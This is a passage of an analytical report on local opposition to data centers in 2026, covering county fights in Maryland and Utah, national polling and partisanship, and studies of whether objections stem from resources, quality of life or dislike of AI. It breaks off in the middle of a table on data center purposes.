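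In December 2025 the county council approved a data center zone of about 2,600 acres around the site. Supporters could call this a restriction, because data centers had previously been eligible for about 5,000 acres of industrial land across the county. Opponents could call it an expansion, because it was 1,000 acres more than the planning commission had recommended. More than 20,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on the decision. (It isn't obvious what a repeal would have restored, or whether it would have left developers with less land.)

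The county board of elections certified the petition, and developers and landowners sued. They won in the circuit court in June, and the Supreme Court of Maryland upheld the ruling on June 30. *Maryland Supreme Court Upholds Decision Blocking Frederick County Data Center Referendum* (Key, 2026) gives two grounds: the petition did not include the "full and accurate text of the law", and the county charter did not allow a referendum on this ordinance at all. The organizers could have avoided the first problem with better paperwork, but they could have done nothing about the second. The court issued only a short order and said it would explain its reasoning later.

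Monterey Park avoided this difficulty because its own council put the question on the ballot. Opponents in Frederick were trying to overturn a decision their council had made and still supported.

The day after the ruling, Fitzwater paused new data center permits and approvals until the end of the year. The pause does not affect projects the county had already approved, including those at Quantum Frederick and those under construction. Fitzwater said the county had no way to revoke approvals. Council member Brad Young disagreed with the pause but still preferred confining data centers to one area with tough rules and "taxing the heck out of them".

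### Calvert County: a petition that began with job listings

Melissa Emmal, who lives in Calvert County on the Chesapeake Bay, learned about a data center there when she came across local job listings from Amazon Web Services. Emails later showed that county staff had been talking to data center developers for years before any of them applied. In March 2026 she started a petition for a moratorium.

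Hines-Acosta reports that by August 18 the petition had 10,225 signatures, three county commissioners had lost re-election, and Amazon's project had been rejected. That day the commissioners adopted a six-month pause.

Calvert could also block a data center on at least one site by refusing to sell the land, a power that most local governments lack in these disputes. On March 24, Natelli Holdings, a family-owned Maryland company, asked to buy 133 acres of county land that the county had intended for a park, according to The BayNet. Natelli offered to build the park elsewhere and to back the promise with a $30 million bond. It also held a public session where residents asked its experts about wastewater, noise and who would eventually run the site. The reports don't connect Natelli's plan with Amazon's, so a refusal to sell may not be what ended the Amazon project.

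Of the four cases, Calvert best supports the view that a campaign can change what a government does. County staff were dealing privately with developers in the years before the petition, and the county adopted a pause within five months of it. WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026) reports that voters removed incumbents in Calvert and Frederick in the June primary. Three of Calvert's commissioners had already lost when the board adopted the pause, so a wish to save their seats does not fully explain the decision. They may have accepted the voters' verdict, or the members who were staying may have pushed for the pause. It is due to run out in February 2027.

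### Box Elder County: a unanimous yes and what followed

Of the four counties, Box Elder in northern Utah faced by far the largest project, Stratos. It was to have up to nine gigawatts of data center capacity and, according to Bryce, could use more than twice as much electricity as the whole state does now. On May 4 the three commissioners approved it despite a crowd of about 900 at the county fairgrounds.

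The state's role makes the commissioners look less free to refuse. Stratos had the backing of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes economic development with a military element. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* says that MIDA's board created the project area on April 24, and that the commissioners' votes ten days later approved an agreement with MIDA and gave the county's consent. Neither vote approved the full project. Box Elder had no rules for data centers at the time, and much of its unincorporated land had no zoning. Commissioner Lee Perry says this left the county little able to block the plan.

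Perry has an obvious interest in saying so, and the commissioners could presumably have withheld their consent. But a refusal might have kept MIDA out of the project without preventing a developer from building on land with no zoning. In Tucson, a unanimous refusal led to a redesign of Project Blue but did not stop it.

The opponents then tried several other routes:

- *Water rights.* Nearly 4,000 people filed formal protests against the developer's water application. The company withdrew the application on May 5, and the protests disappeared with it, as Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. The company planned to refile, and another entity had already applied for water for the same project, so opponents had to start again.
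- *A referendum.* On May 28 the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, rejected two applications for a public vote. In KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*, he explained that the commissioners' resolutions were "administrative actions" and not new laws, so voters could not challenge them. The opponents appealed. Banta (2026), in *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*, reports that the case turns partly on whether the county's consent is "irrevocable" under state law.
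- *A constitutional challenge.* On June 3 an advocacy group and five residents sued MIDA. Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026) argues that the state constitution never authorized an unelected body to hold such powers.

They had more success changing the project. In early June the developer, Kevin O'Leary, agreed to remove about 20,000 acres, roughly half the project area. KPCW's *Kevin O'Leary to scale back Utah project* (2026) reports that he was responding to demands from Stuart Adams, the president of the state senate, who also led MIDA's board.

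Later that month Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost the Republican primary. Utah News Dispatch reported early results of nearly 54 percent for Perry's challenger and nearly 52 percent for Bingham's. Adams lost too. In FOX 13's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*, Perry said he lost his seat because of his vote. He said he would vote the same way again, but would make state leaders explain in public why they were "forcing it down our throat".

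A little outside money reached this race. A Democratic campaign firm spent nearly $11,000 on mailers, advertisements and a website under the name "Republicans Against the Stratos Project Data Center", as KSL's *Democratic firm behind 'Republican' campaign seeks to oust commissioners over data center* reported. Bingham's margin was small enough that the advertisements could have affected the result. But they can't explain the crowd at the fairgrounds, which gathered before the campaign against the commissioners began.

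"Elections change personnel, they don't change the work in front of us," the developers said in KSL's *Data center developers move forward despite voter backlash aimed at Sen. Adams*. By late July, MIDA said it was on pause while it waited for permit requests, but O'Leary said in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Designing the Box Elder County data center is 'full steam ahead'* (2026) that the design work was continuing.

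On October 1 the project was still in "pre-development", with three lawsuits pending, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Paul Palandjian, O'Leary's business partner, said the first phase of power generation would not exceed 1.5 gigawatts. He also promised that the finished campus would use less than 900,000 gallons of water a day, or about 1,000 acre-feet a year.

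On December 2 the commissioners unanimously banned large data centers from the county's unincorporated land. The limits are 10 megawatts and 10 acre-feet of water a year. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that Stratos is exempt. Its first phase alone would have 150 times the permitted power, and the full project would use about 100 times the permitted water. The commissioners also zoned the unzoned land, so future developers will have to go before the planning commission. Perry, who leaves office in January, wished the county had passed such a law years ago.

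Under Bryce's rules, this ordinance would count as one restriction, the same as Harford's ban. But Harford's ban keeps data centers off the golf course unless someone overturns it, while the project that people protested in Box Elder can go ahead.

### Comparing the four counties

| County | Mobilization | Officials' position | Legal route | Stage of project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harford | 5,793 signatures; 46 speakers on June 9 | Executive opposed from April; council unanimous by June | County ordinance | Landowner's plan, no known application | Permanent ban |
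| Frederick | More than 20,000 signatures | Council approved a data center zone; executive later paused new approvals | Referendum, which the courts blocked | Approved and partly under construction | Zone stands; pause on new approvals |
| Calvert | 10,225 signatures | Staff in talks with developers; commissioners later adopted a pause | County decisions | Proposed | Amazon project rejected; six-month pause |
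| Box Elder | About 900 at hearing; nearly 4,000 water protests | Commissioners and state leaders in favor | Referendum refused; lawsuits pending | State and county had approved the project area | Stratos continues; ban on later large projects |

The campaigns that won were not consistently larger than those that lost. Petition signatures equal about 2 percent of the 2020 census population in Harford, 7 percent in Frederick and 11 percent in Calvert. The water protests in Box Elder equal about 7 percent. Some signers surely live elsewhere, since anyone can sign an online petition, but Harford, which has the strictest ban, appears to have had the smallest petition for its population.

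Timing looks more important. Harford and Calvert acted before any data center had its approvals. In Frederick and Box Elder, opponents were trying to undo a decision, and the law gave voters no clear right to do so. Frederick is the more useful case because even an executive willing to pause data centers could not affect those already approved.

Courts can reopen a decision if the government made it improperly. In Prince William County, Virginia, three nonprofits sued over Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers next to Manassas National Battlefield Park. On March 31 the Virginia Court of Appeals found that the county had not followed its public notice requirements. In April, Compass, one of the two developers, withdrew its plans in the county. Bryce attributes the withdrawal to pushback from residents, but the ruling was probably at least as important. David Duncan, who heads one of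 the nonprofits, told Hines-Acosta that if the county had followed the rules, "I don't know that we could have stopped them."

The officials' position also matches the results, but this is close to circular, because a council that votes for a ban supports one by definition. Their position before the campaign began matters more. Cassilly was already skeptical, so Harford's campaign had less persuading to do. Calvert's staff had been dealing with developers, so the campaign there probably achieved more, though it won a weaker restriction. Bans are therefore a doubtful measure of the movement's strength, since the strictest rules may come from places where officials needed the least convincing.

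Four counties are too few to show how much each factor matters. Harford had an early-stage plan and a friendly executive, and Box Elder had neither, so comparing them doesn't show which factor made the difference. Three of the four counties are in the same state and share a grid, an election calendar and a legislature. Some outcomes are also provisional. In May, Stratos had no tenants, and if none sign up, the opponents in Box Elder may get what they wanted without winning a vote or lawsuit on the project.

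All four also had large, visible campaigns, so they don't show what happens where nobody protests. Harford may once have been such a place. Cassilly says companies interested in building data centers approached his administration over the previous year. If he turned them away, he did it before Cornell heard about the golf course, and no tracker would have recorded it.

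## What opinion polls show about opposition and party

Few of a county's residents sign a petition or speak at a hearing, so it takes a poll to find out what the rest think. Two polls from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. In January, the London firm Public First polled Americans for the news organization POLITICO and found that 37 percent supported a data center within three miles of their home, 28 percent opposed one and 36 percent did neither (Plautz and Marshall 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller 2026) described most voters as "blasé". But in March, Gallup found that 71 percent opposed an AI data center in their area, while only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant there (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

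Opinion turned against data centers in 2026, but probably by less than 43 points in two months. Much of the difference between the polls comes from how the pollsters asked their questions.

Later polls consistently found more opposition than support, but the level of opposition varied. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) put local opposition at 65 percent in April. The news site BTW reported that POLITICO's figure for July was 41 percent, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported that Heatmap Pro found 75 percent in August.

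The fall polls were no closer together than the earlier ones. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) reported 50 percent opposed in October. In a poll that CNBC reported the same month, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63 percent were opposed and 13 percent were in favor. After the midterm elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported 57 percent opposed and 35 percent in favor.

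| Poll | Date | Sample | Location asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech/YouGov | December 1–9, 2025 | 2,247 registered voters, online | Local area (hyperscale) | Over 60% |
| Change Research | December 5–10, 2025 | 1,520 registered voters, online | Local area | 52% |
| POLITICO | January 16–19, 2026 | 2,093 adults, online | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults, by phone | "In your area" (AI) | 71% |
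| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters, online | Local area | 65% |
| POLITICO | July | Americans | Within three miles of home | 41% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters, by text and web | Near where they live | 75% |
| CNBC report | October | Voters | Nearby (AI) | 63% |
| POLITICO | October | Americans | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters, by phone and online | In their community | 57% |

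### Why the totals differ

Many Americans had no settled view of data centers at the start of 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), based on a January survey of 8,512 adults, found that 25 percent had heard nothing at all about them and another 50 percent had heard only a little. The answer choices a pollster offers such people can greatly change the result.

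POLITICO's respondents can say that they neither support nor oppose a data center, and about 35 percent did so in July. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and about 2 percent gave no opinion. Counting only people who took a side, 63 percent were opposed in POLITICO's July poll and 72 percent in Gallup's, which narrows the gap between the polls from 30 points to 9.

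POLITICO's January result is still odd after this adjustment. Of those who took a side, 43 percent were opposed, compared with 59 percent in Change Research's poll a month earlier. Change Research surveyed only registered voters, which may explain part of the gap. POLITICO also asked about train stations, highways and warehouses, and a data center may have seemed more ordinary alongside them.

A middle option can also attract more respondents than a neutral one. For *Data Center National Polling* (2026), the advocacy group ARI had Morning Consult ask 2,202 registered voters in July which of three views was closest to their own. Forty-two percent chose the view that data centers provide benefits but need stronger rules. Twenty-nine percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14 percent wanted communities to support it. ARI added the first two groups to get its headline figure of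 71 percent. That happens to match Gallup's number, but most of ARI's 71 percent had chosen a statement that data centers provide benefits.

Distance also affects opposition, but it can't explain why POLITICO's figures are low. In April, Change Research found that 53 percent opposed building data centers nationally, 65 percent locally, and 73 to 74 percent on property near their homes. POLITICO's question about data centers "within three miles" should therefore draw at least as much opposition as questions about "your area", yet POLITICO's totals are the lowest.

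Mentioning AI in a poll question seems to make little difference to the level of opposition. Change Research tested two versions of its April question, one of which said that data centers power technologies such as AI. National opposition was 55 percent with that wording and 51 percent without it, and the local results barely differed. Gallup would probably have found a large majority opposed even if its question had not mentioned AI.

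There is also little sign that phone interviews inflated Gallup's result. In an online poll by Change Research less than three weeks later, about 10 percent of respondents took no side on a local data center. Of those who did, 72 percent were opposed, the same as in Gallup's poll.

Information in the question may have mattered more. Respondents to Clark and Halsey's Caltech survey first read how much water and electricity a Microsoft data center in Iowa used in one month. More than 60 percent then opposed a hyperscale data center in their area, and about a quarter were not sure. Change Research, which gave respondents no such text, found 52 percent opposed that same week. Everyone in the Caltech survey read the figures, so it can't show how much they raised opposition, and the word "hyperscale" may also have affected the answers. Some respondents also read that the water would supply seven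 golf courses, or that the electricity would power 100,000 homes, but these comparisons made little difference.

### How fast opinion changed

Because wording matters this much, only repeated questions can show a trend.

| Question | Share opposed |
|---|---|
| Change Research, local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro, near where they live | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (May), 75% (August) |
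| POLITICO, within three miles | 28% (January 2026), 41% (July), 50% (October) |
| Rasmussen Reports, in their community | 52% (July 2026), 57% (November) |

All four figures rose, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) figure also rose, from 49 percent in spring to 61 percent in summer. Rasmussen's increase is only slightly larger than sampling error, but the other increases are far too large to be due to chance.

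Heatmap Pro's figure rose 20 points between February and May but only four more by August, perhaps because few people were left to persuade. POLITICO's respondents kept changing their views in the fall, but many more of them had been neutral.

The Change Research series is the most useful for explaining the rejections because it shows that opinion turned before the surge of refusals and moratoriums in 2026. In March 2025, voters favored a data center in their area by 51 to 26 percent, but by December a majority was opposed. Councils may therefore have been responding to public opposition, although news of each refusal could also have persuaded more people to oppose data centers.

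### Is the opposition cross-partisan?

In July, Long and Blaeser (2026) called Americans' views of data centers "increasingly sour and politically polarized" in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*. In September, the Associated Press (2026) reported on a different poll under the headline *There's One Issue Where Republicans and Democrats Are Unified Before The Midterms*. Both descriptions are partly right, because the parties moved in the same direction at different speeds.

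| POLITICO Poll, within three miles | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harris voters opposed | 33% | 53% |
| Trump voters opposed | 26% | 33% |
| Gap in opposition | 7 points | 20 points |
| Harris voters in support | 36% | 22% |
| Trump voters in support | 45% | 34% |
| Gap in support | 9 points | 12 points |

The gap between Harris and Trump voters nearly tripled on opposition to data centers but barely grew on support. Support fell by similar amounts in both groups, 14 points among Harris voters and 11 among Trump voters. But Harris voters moved to opposition, while some Trump voters moved only as far as "neither". Trump voters were evenly split in July, so the public was far from united against data centers.

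Other polls find most Republicans opposed. In Change Research's April survey, 53 to 55 percent of Republicans opposed local data center construction, compared with 73 to 76 percent of Democrats. Opposition was more lopsided in Heatmap Pro's August results, where opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats.

Heatmap Pro and POLITICO found almost the same gap between the parties. In POLITICO's July poll, support minus opposition was plus 1 among Trump voters and minus 31 among Harris voters, a difference of 32 points. Heatmap Pro's figures for Republicans and Democrats also differ by 32 points. The results differ on whether Republicans as a group are opposed. One likely reason is that Republicans without a firm view lean against a data center when a pollster makes it harder to give a neutral answer.

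In Gallup's poll, the parties differ mainly in how strongly they are opposed. Jones reports that majorities of every party group were opposed overall, and that 56 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of independents and 39 percent of Republicans were *strongly* opposed. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same three figures as the shares with a "not in my backyard" attitude, which could be misread to mean that most Republicans were not opposed. The figures can't be totals, because three groups at 56, 48 and 39 percent could not produce a national total of 71 percent.

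The partisan gap may be older than POLITICO's figures suggest. In December 2025, Change Research found that 47 percent of Republican-leaning voters and 24 percent of Democratic-leaning voters supported local data center construction, a 23-point difference. The parties were also 23 points apart on national construction in December, and 23 to 29 points apart in April, depending on the wording.

Much of the difference between the parties comes from liberal Democrats. Pew found in January that 57 percent of them thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs. Thirty-five percent of moderate and conservative Democrats thought so, close to the 33 percent of Republicans who did.

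President Trump's support for data centers probably adds to the divide. In POLITICO's January poll, 49 percent of Harris voters backed a plan to build more data centers across the country, but only 28 percent did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centers. The second version added both Trump and AI. In Change Research's test, mentioning AI lowered national support by just two points, so Trump's name probably accounts for most of the difference. By October, nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January. The issue could become more partisan as more people associate data centers with Republicans.

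It had not yet done so among Trump's most committed supporters. In the October poll that CNBC reported, nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of home and only 29 percent supported one. Some people evidently want the technology but don't want a data center near home, as Rabb's argument about local stakes would predict.

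A surprising 55 percent of Republicans also supported a national halt in Heatmap's May survey of 4,118 registered voters, along with 58 percent of independents and 66 percent of Democrats. The idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Republican support might not last if a campaign reminded voters of this.

The movement is cross-partisan in that it draws substantial support from both parties, but calling it "beyond party" goes too far. Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans, feel more strongly about the issue, and moved further against data centers during the first half of 2026.

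### The reasons opponents gave

In April, Gallup used a separate web survey to ask opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 22 percent mentioned quality of life, one in five higher utility bills, and 16 percent pollution. The Washington Times reports that 14 percent expressed generally negative views of AI.

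Most of these reasons are the material stakes that Rabb lists. Resentment of elites and Big Tech, which Bryce emphasizes, is not among the main categories. This is evidence against it being a common conscious motive, although people may give pollsters the reason that sounds most respectable. The answer "water" is also ambiguous, since one person may be worried about a well and another about the planet.

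Far more people express concern about electricity prices when a pollster mentions them than name prices unprompted as their reason for opposing a data center. In a December Change Research poll, 65 percent of respondents said they were "very concerned" about the effect of data centers on energy prices, and another 23 percent were somewhat concerned. In a January POLITICO poll, respondents ranked higher prices and the risk of blackouts as their top worries.

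Gallup's March survey gives another reason to doubt that prices are the main cause. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who weren't worried. The gap was much smaller between people who were worried about the availability and cost of energy and those who weren't, at 73 percent compared with 65 percent.

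The parties seem to share a concern about prices. In a poll by Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group, 62 percent of liberals and 67 percent of conservatives picked higher utility costs as one of the most concerning effects. The gap between the parties in Pew's poll was also smaller on energy costs (11 points) than on the environment (19 points). These results are better evidence of a shared grievance than the party totals are.

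Pew found that two-thirds of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. These results suggest that Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centers, was wrong to tell Gioino that opponents are "uninformed". People who already dislike data centers may read more about them, but the results give no sign that hearing more makes people more favorable.

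Payments may not win people over either. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports an October survey that asked 2,500 registered voters how large a one-time payment they would need to accept a data center nearby. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among the rest, the median was around $10,000, so an offer of that size would satisfy perhaps a quarter of voters. The developer NorthPoint proposed paying that amount to residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, who compared it to a bribe.

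This is hard to explain by material concerns alone, since people will generally accept some amount of money to put up with noise or a higher bill. Some may distrust the offer, or think no amount of money could make up for harm to their health or water. It is also easy to refuse money that is only hypothetical. By contrast, POLITICO's January poll found that a small cost, an extra $10 on monthly energy bills, was enough to halve support for a local data center.

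### From an opinion to a hearing

Most opponents do not knowingly live near a data center. Only 8 percent of Americans are sure that they live near one, and 23 percent think they might, according to Fortune (2026). Pew estimates that 38 percent live within five miles of one, so many people evidently have a data center nearby without knowing it.

In POLITICO's January poll, support for a new data center was highest among people living closest to an existing one. Fifty-three percent of those within a mile would support a new one, compared with 31 percent of those at least 20 miles away. This seems to contradict Rabb's account, in which opposition should be strongest near the site. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city dwellers are more used to such development. Existing data centers are also often smaller than the new campuses, and living near one is different from learning that a developer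 wants to build another behind your house. The result still suggests that opposition depends more on people's fears about a proposal than on their experience with data centers.

Answering a poll takes little effort, but attending a hearing takes an evening or more, and people first have to know that a specific project exists and when officials will vote on it. Harford County has about 260,000 residents, perhaps 200,000 of them adults. If 48 percent of those adults were strongly opposed, as in Gallup's national sample, that would be 96,000 people. The signatures on the county's petition equal about 6 percent of that number. Even if all 46 speakers at the June hearing were opponents, they would be fewer than one in 2,000 of those 96,000.

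People who attend hearings on data centers are more one-sided than the public. In Gallup's poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by less than three to one, but strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about seven to one. At the hearing in Pocatello, Idaho, opponents outnumbered supporters by at least 20 to one. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, has noticed that supporters in northeastern Pennsylvania also seem less committed than opponents. A council that judges opinion by its hearings will usually be right about which side is larger, but will overestimate the margin.

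## Studies that test why people object

People who speak at hearings mostly talk about wells, power bills and noise. Some may also dislike artificial intelligence, or the companies building it, and a zoning vote is one of the few ways they can act on that. Which motive is stronger matters in practice, because a developer can install quieter fans but can do very little for a resident who thinks AI will put her children out of work.

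Two bloggers who both worry about the dangers of AI disagree about why people object to data centers. Andy Masley thinks opponents mostly mean what they say, and that years of alarming news coverage have taught them to expect damage to their water and power supplies. He admits that this conclusion is convenient for him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, thinks opponents first dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then find a reason to object, such as water or noise.

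### The reasons opponents give

Masley relies heavily on the reasons opponents gave Gallup. Besides the 14 percent who expressed negative views of AI in general, 13 percent raised a specific worry such as misuse, ethics or privacy, according to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*. Some people may have done both, so Masley puts the share who mentioned AI between 14 and 27 percent. But he leaves out the 12 percent who were worried about jobs or about AI replacing employees. If all of those answers were about AI and nobody fell into two categories, the share who mentioned AI would be 39 percent. Most opponents still didn't mention AI, but their share may be smaller than the three-quarters Masley claims.

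The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute, surveyed 3,200 adults in June and found much the same. Opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment", and "water" and "power" came up most often among both Democrats and Republicans. But the institute also asked people to rate how much five factors, including AI development, had influenced them. Close to 80 percent said all five had influenced them.

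Few people bring up AI unprompted, but when a pollster lists it, most agree that it matters. The first result may understate concern about AI, because the survey question had already described the data center as supporting AI and respondents may have seen no need to repeat it. The second may overstate concern, because it is easy to agree with every item on a list.

People also expressed more resentment of technology companies when a survey gave them a list of reasons. The consulting firm Milltown Partners, which advises leading AI labs (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026), surveyed 6,872 registered voters, and 67 percent cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers. Fifty-nine percent cited the prospect of companies keeping most of the gains from AI, while roughly half were concerned about the local environment (Bove, *Tech companies dealing with data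 center protests locally*, 2026).

The survey got attention for a different finding, that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center. The share among all Americans is also 8 percent, which suggests that living near a data center makes little difference to people's views, as Pew also found. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch told Bove that some people now oppose data centers far from home because "what they oppose is AI". But the finding doesn't show that opponents are indifferent to local effects, since people with no data center nearby can still worry that one will be built.

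People name local effects that only neighbors would notice, such as noise, less often than other local effects. In a Caltech survey, 27 percent named water use as their major concern, 12 percent named groundwater contamination, and 5 percent named noise.

### What people wrote on Reddit

In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied Reddit posts rather than survey answers, which people write knowing that a researcher will read them. They collected 798 posts about data centers and 102,328 comments, spanning more than a decade and ending in January 2026. A language model, DeepSeek v3.1, labeled each post as for data centers, against them or neither, and explained the label in a sentence or two. About 31 percent of the posts were against data centers, 12 percent were in favor, and the rest took no side.

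The researchers then had software group the 243 opposing posts by the similarity of those explanations:

| Theme | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource consumption and scarcity | 104 | 42.8% |
| Community resistance and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, such as calls for a pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability | 20 | 8.2% |
| Not assigned to a group | 5 | 2.1% |

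None of the groups is about AI as such. This seems to support Masley, but the labeling rules made that result more likely. The researchers told the model to count as opposition to data centers any post that expressed concern about resources, financial burdens or health, so a post about fears for a town's water would count even if its author wanted the data center built. They had no similar rule for dislike of AI, so a complaint that AI is ruining the internet might not count.

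The labels are also imperfect. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, and a score of 1 is perfect. It was 0.786 between the two human reviewers and averaged 0.656 between the model and the reviewers. The model labeled 96 posts as favorable, but the researchers kept only 12 of them when they looked for themes, because the others didn't fit a theme or seemed mislabeled. The software grouped the model's explanations of the posts rather than the posts themselves, and those explanations may be tidier than what people wrote.

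Reddit users aren't typical of people who live near proposed data centers, some of the posts are about projects in Canada, and the data end just before most of the 2026 fights. Even so, the second-largest group of posts is useful evidence for Astra Taylor's point about secrecy. In these posts, users complain about how officials approve projects and what they keep from residents, which has little to do with AI or the building itself. One user asked why the government of New Brunswick was trying to attract a 400-megawatt data center while warning residents about blackouts.

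The posts that drew the most attention differed from typical ones. Seven posts containing the phrase "Bernie Sanders", mostly about his call for a pause on AI data centers, collected nearly 60,000 upvotes and comments. In the comments on opposing posts, people mostly discussed power plants and cooling. Koyama and colleagues conclude that anyone who reads only the most popular posts will overestimate political motives. Many readers may have upvoted the Sanders posts because they wanted to slow down AI, but upvotes alone can't confirm this.

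Mowshowitz would discount most of this evidence because he doesn't think people know why they oppose data centers. He may be right about some people. But if their stated reasons don't count, then showing that they object because of a hidden dislike of AI requires another kind of evidence.

### Quality of life and electricity prices

Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, examined which beliefs correlated with support for a data center instead of asking people for their reasons. His survey, which YouGov conducted in November 2025, asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility nearby would affect quality of life, economic growth, long-term employment, pollution and the price of electricity. Respondents also rated four possible projects: a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large e-commerce warehouse.

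The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that 66 percent of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58 percent expected more pollution. Nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them.

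That comparison exaggerates the importance of prices if people who expect higher bills also tend to expect more pollution and fewer jobs, because those other beliefs would account for some of the 36-point difference. To separate the effects, Ansolabehere used a regression, a statistical method that in effect compares people who gave the same answers about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life but different answers about electricity. The difference fell by about half. Quality of life was the strongest predictor of support. It was nearly three times as important as anything else according to the Salata Institute, or twice as important as electricity prices according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*.

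These are associations, and they could arise in several ways. People may oppose a data center because they think it would spoil their town. Or they may dislike it first, perhaps because of AI, and then say it would spoil the town. "Quality of life" is also so broad that saying a project would harm it is almost the same as opposing the project, so the answer predicts opposition well but does little to explain it.

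The regression may also understate the effect of prices. A family might oppose a data center because a higher power bill would make life harder. Comparing only people with the same view of quality of life removes that part of the bill's effect. So the survey casts doubt on the idea that electricity prices are the only cause of opposition, but it doesn't show that they are a minor cause.

It also can't settle the dispute between Masley and Mowshowitz, because none of the five beliefs is about AI. If disliking AI makes people more pessimistic about all of a data center's effects, that dislike could explain all five answers.

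### Data centers compared with other buildings

Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, below car factories (0.57) and warehouses (0.61) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37).

The University of Virginia institute, now called the National Security Institute, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills in a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three but, with data centers, were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

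Because people were randomly assigned a facility, those who answered about landfills should be similar to those who answered about data centers, so a large difference in their answers must come from the facility. But a data center differs from a landfill in many ways besides its connection to AI. It is less familiar, it has been in the news more, and people expect it to use a lot of power. An experiment that changes all of these at once can show that people judge data centers differently without showing that AI is the reason.

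The institute could strengthen its conclusion by showing that views of AI predict opposition to data centers but not to warehouses. That would still be an association, because researchers can't randomly assign people to dislike AI. The monitor's summary gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the opposition the institute attributes to AI. The institute also has a stake in the subject, since it regards data centers as vital to national security and has a consortium of industry partners, according to its *Advanced computing* page.

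Timing probably explains part of the disagreement with Harvard. In November 2025, about 40 percent of Ansolabehere's respondents supported a local data center and 32 percent opposed one. By August 2026, data centers were the least popular of ten kinds of local development in a poll of 2,007 adults by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers built. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports net support (the share in favor minus the share opposed) of minus 20 points for a data center and plus 21 for a warehouse. If nearby land had no other viable use, 49 percent would leave it empty and 33 percent would have a data center there. People may have judged data centers much like other industrial projects in 2025 and stopped doing so in 2026.

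Comparing data centers with other buildings can also help separate objections to AI from objections to the companies behind it. Masley notes that Amazon's warehouses are popular, and so are most of the companies building the largest data centers. Only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7 percent of Microsoft and 8 percent of Amazon, though 22 percent strongly disapprove of Meta. This is good evidence against Bryce's suspicion that opposition reflects a general wish to punish Big Tech. It is weaker evidence about whether people object to AI, because someone can like Amazon's deliveries and still not want the company to automate their job.

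Mowshowitz makes a similar argument using transmission lines. He thinks they do almost no harm, yet they poll about as badly as coal plants, so he infers that many people object to building anything. But new housing and highways did well in ITIF's poll, at plus 43 and plus 30, so any general dislike of construction has large exceptions.

### Changing what the data center is for

A more direct test is to keep the building and change its purpose. Public First asked about four things to "build more of" in America:

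| Purpose | Support | Oppose | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Data centers for government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
| Office space for a new American AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
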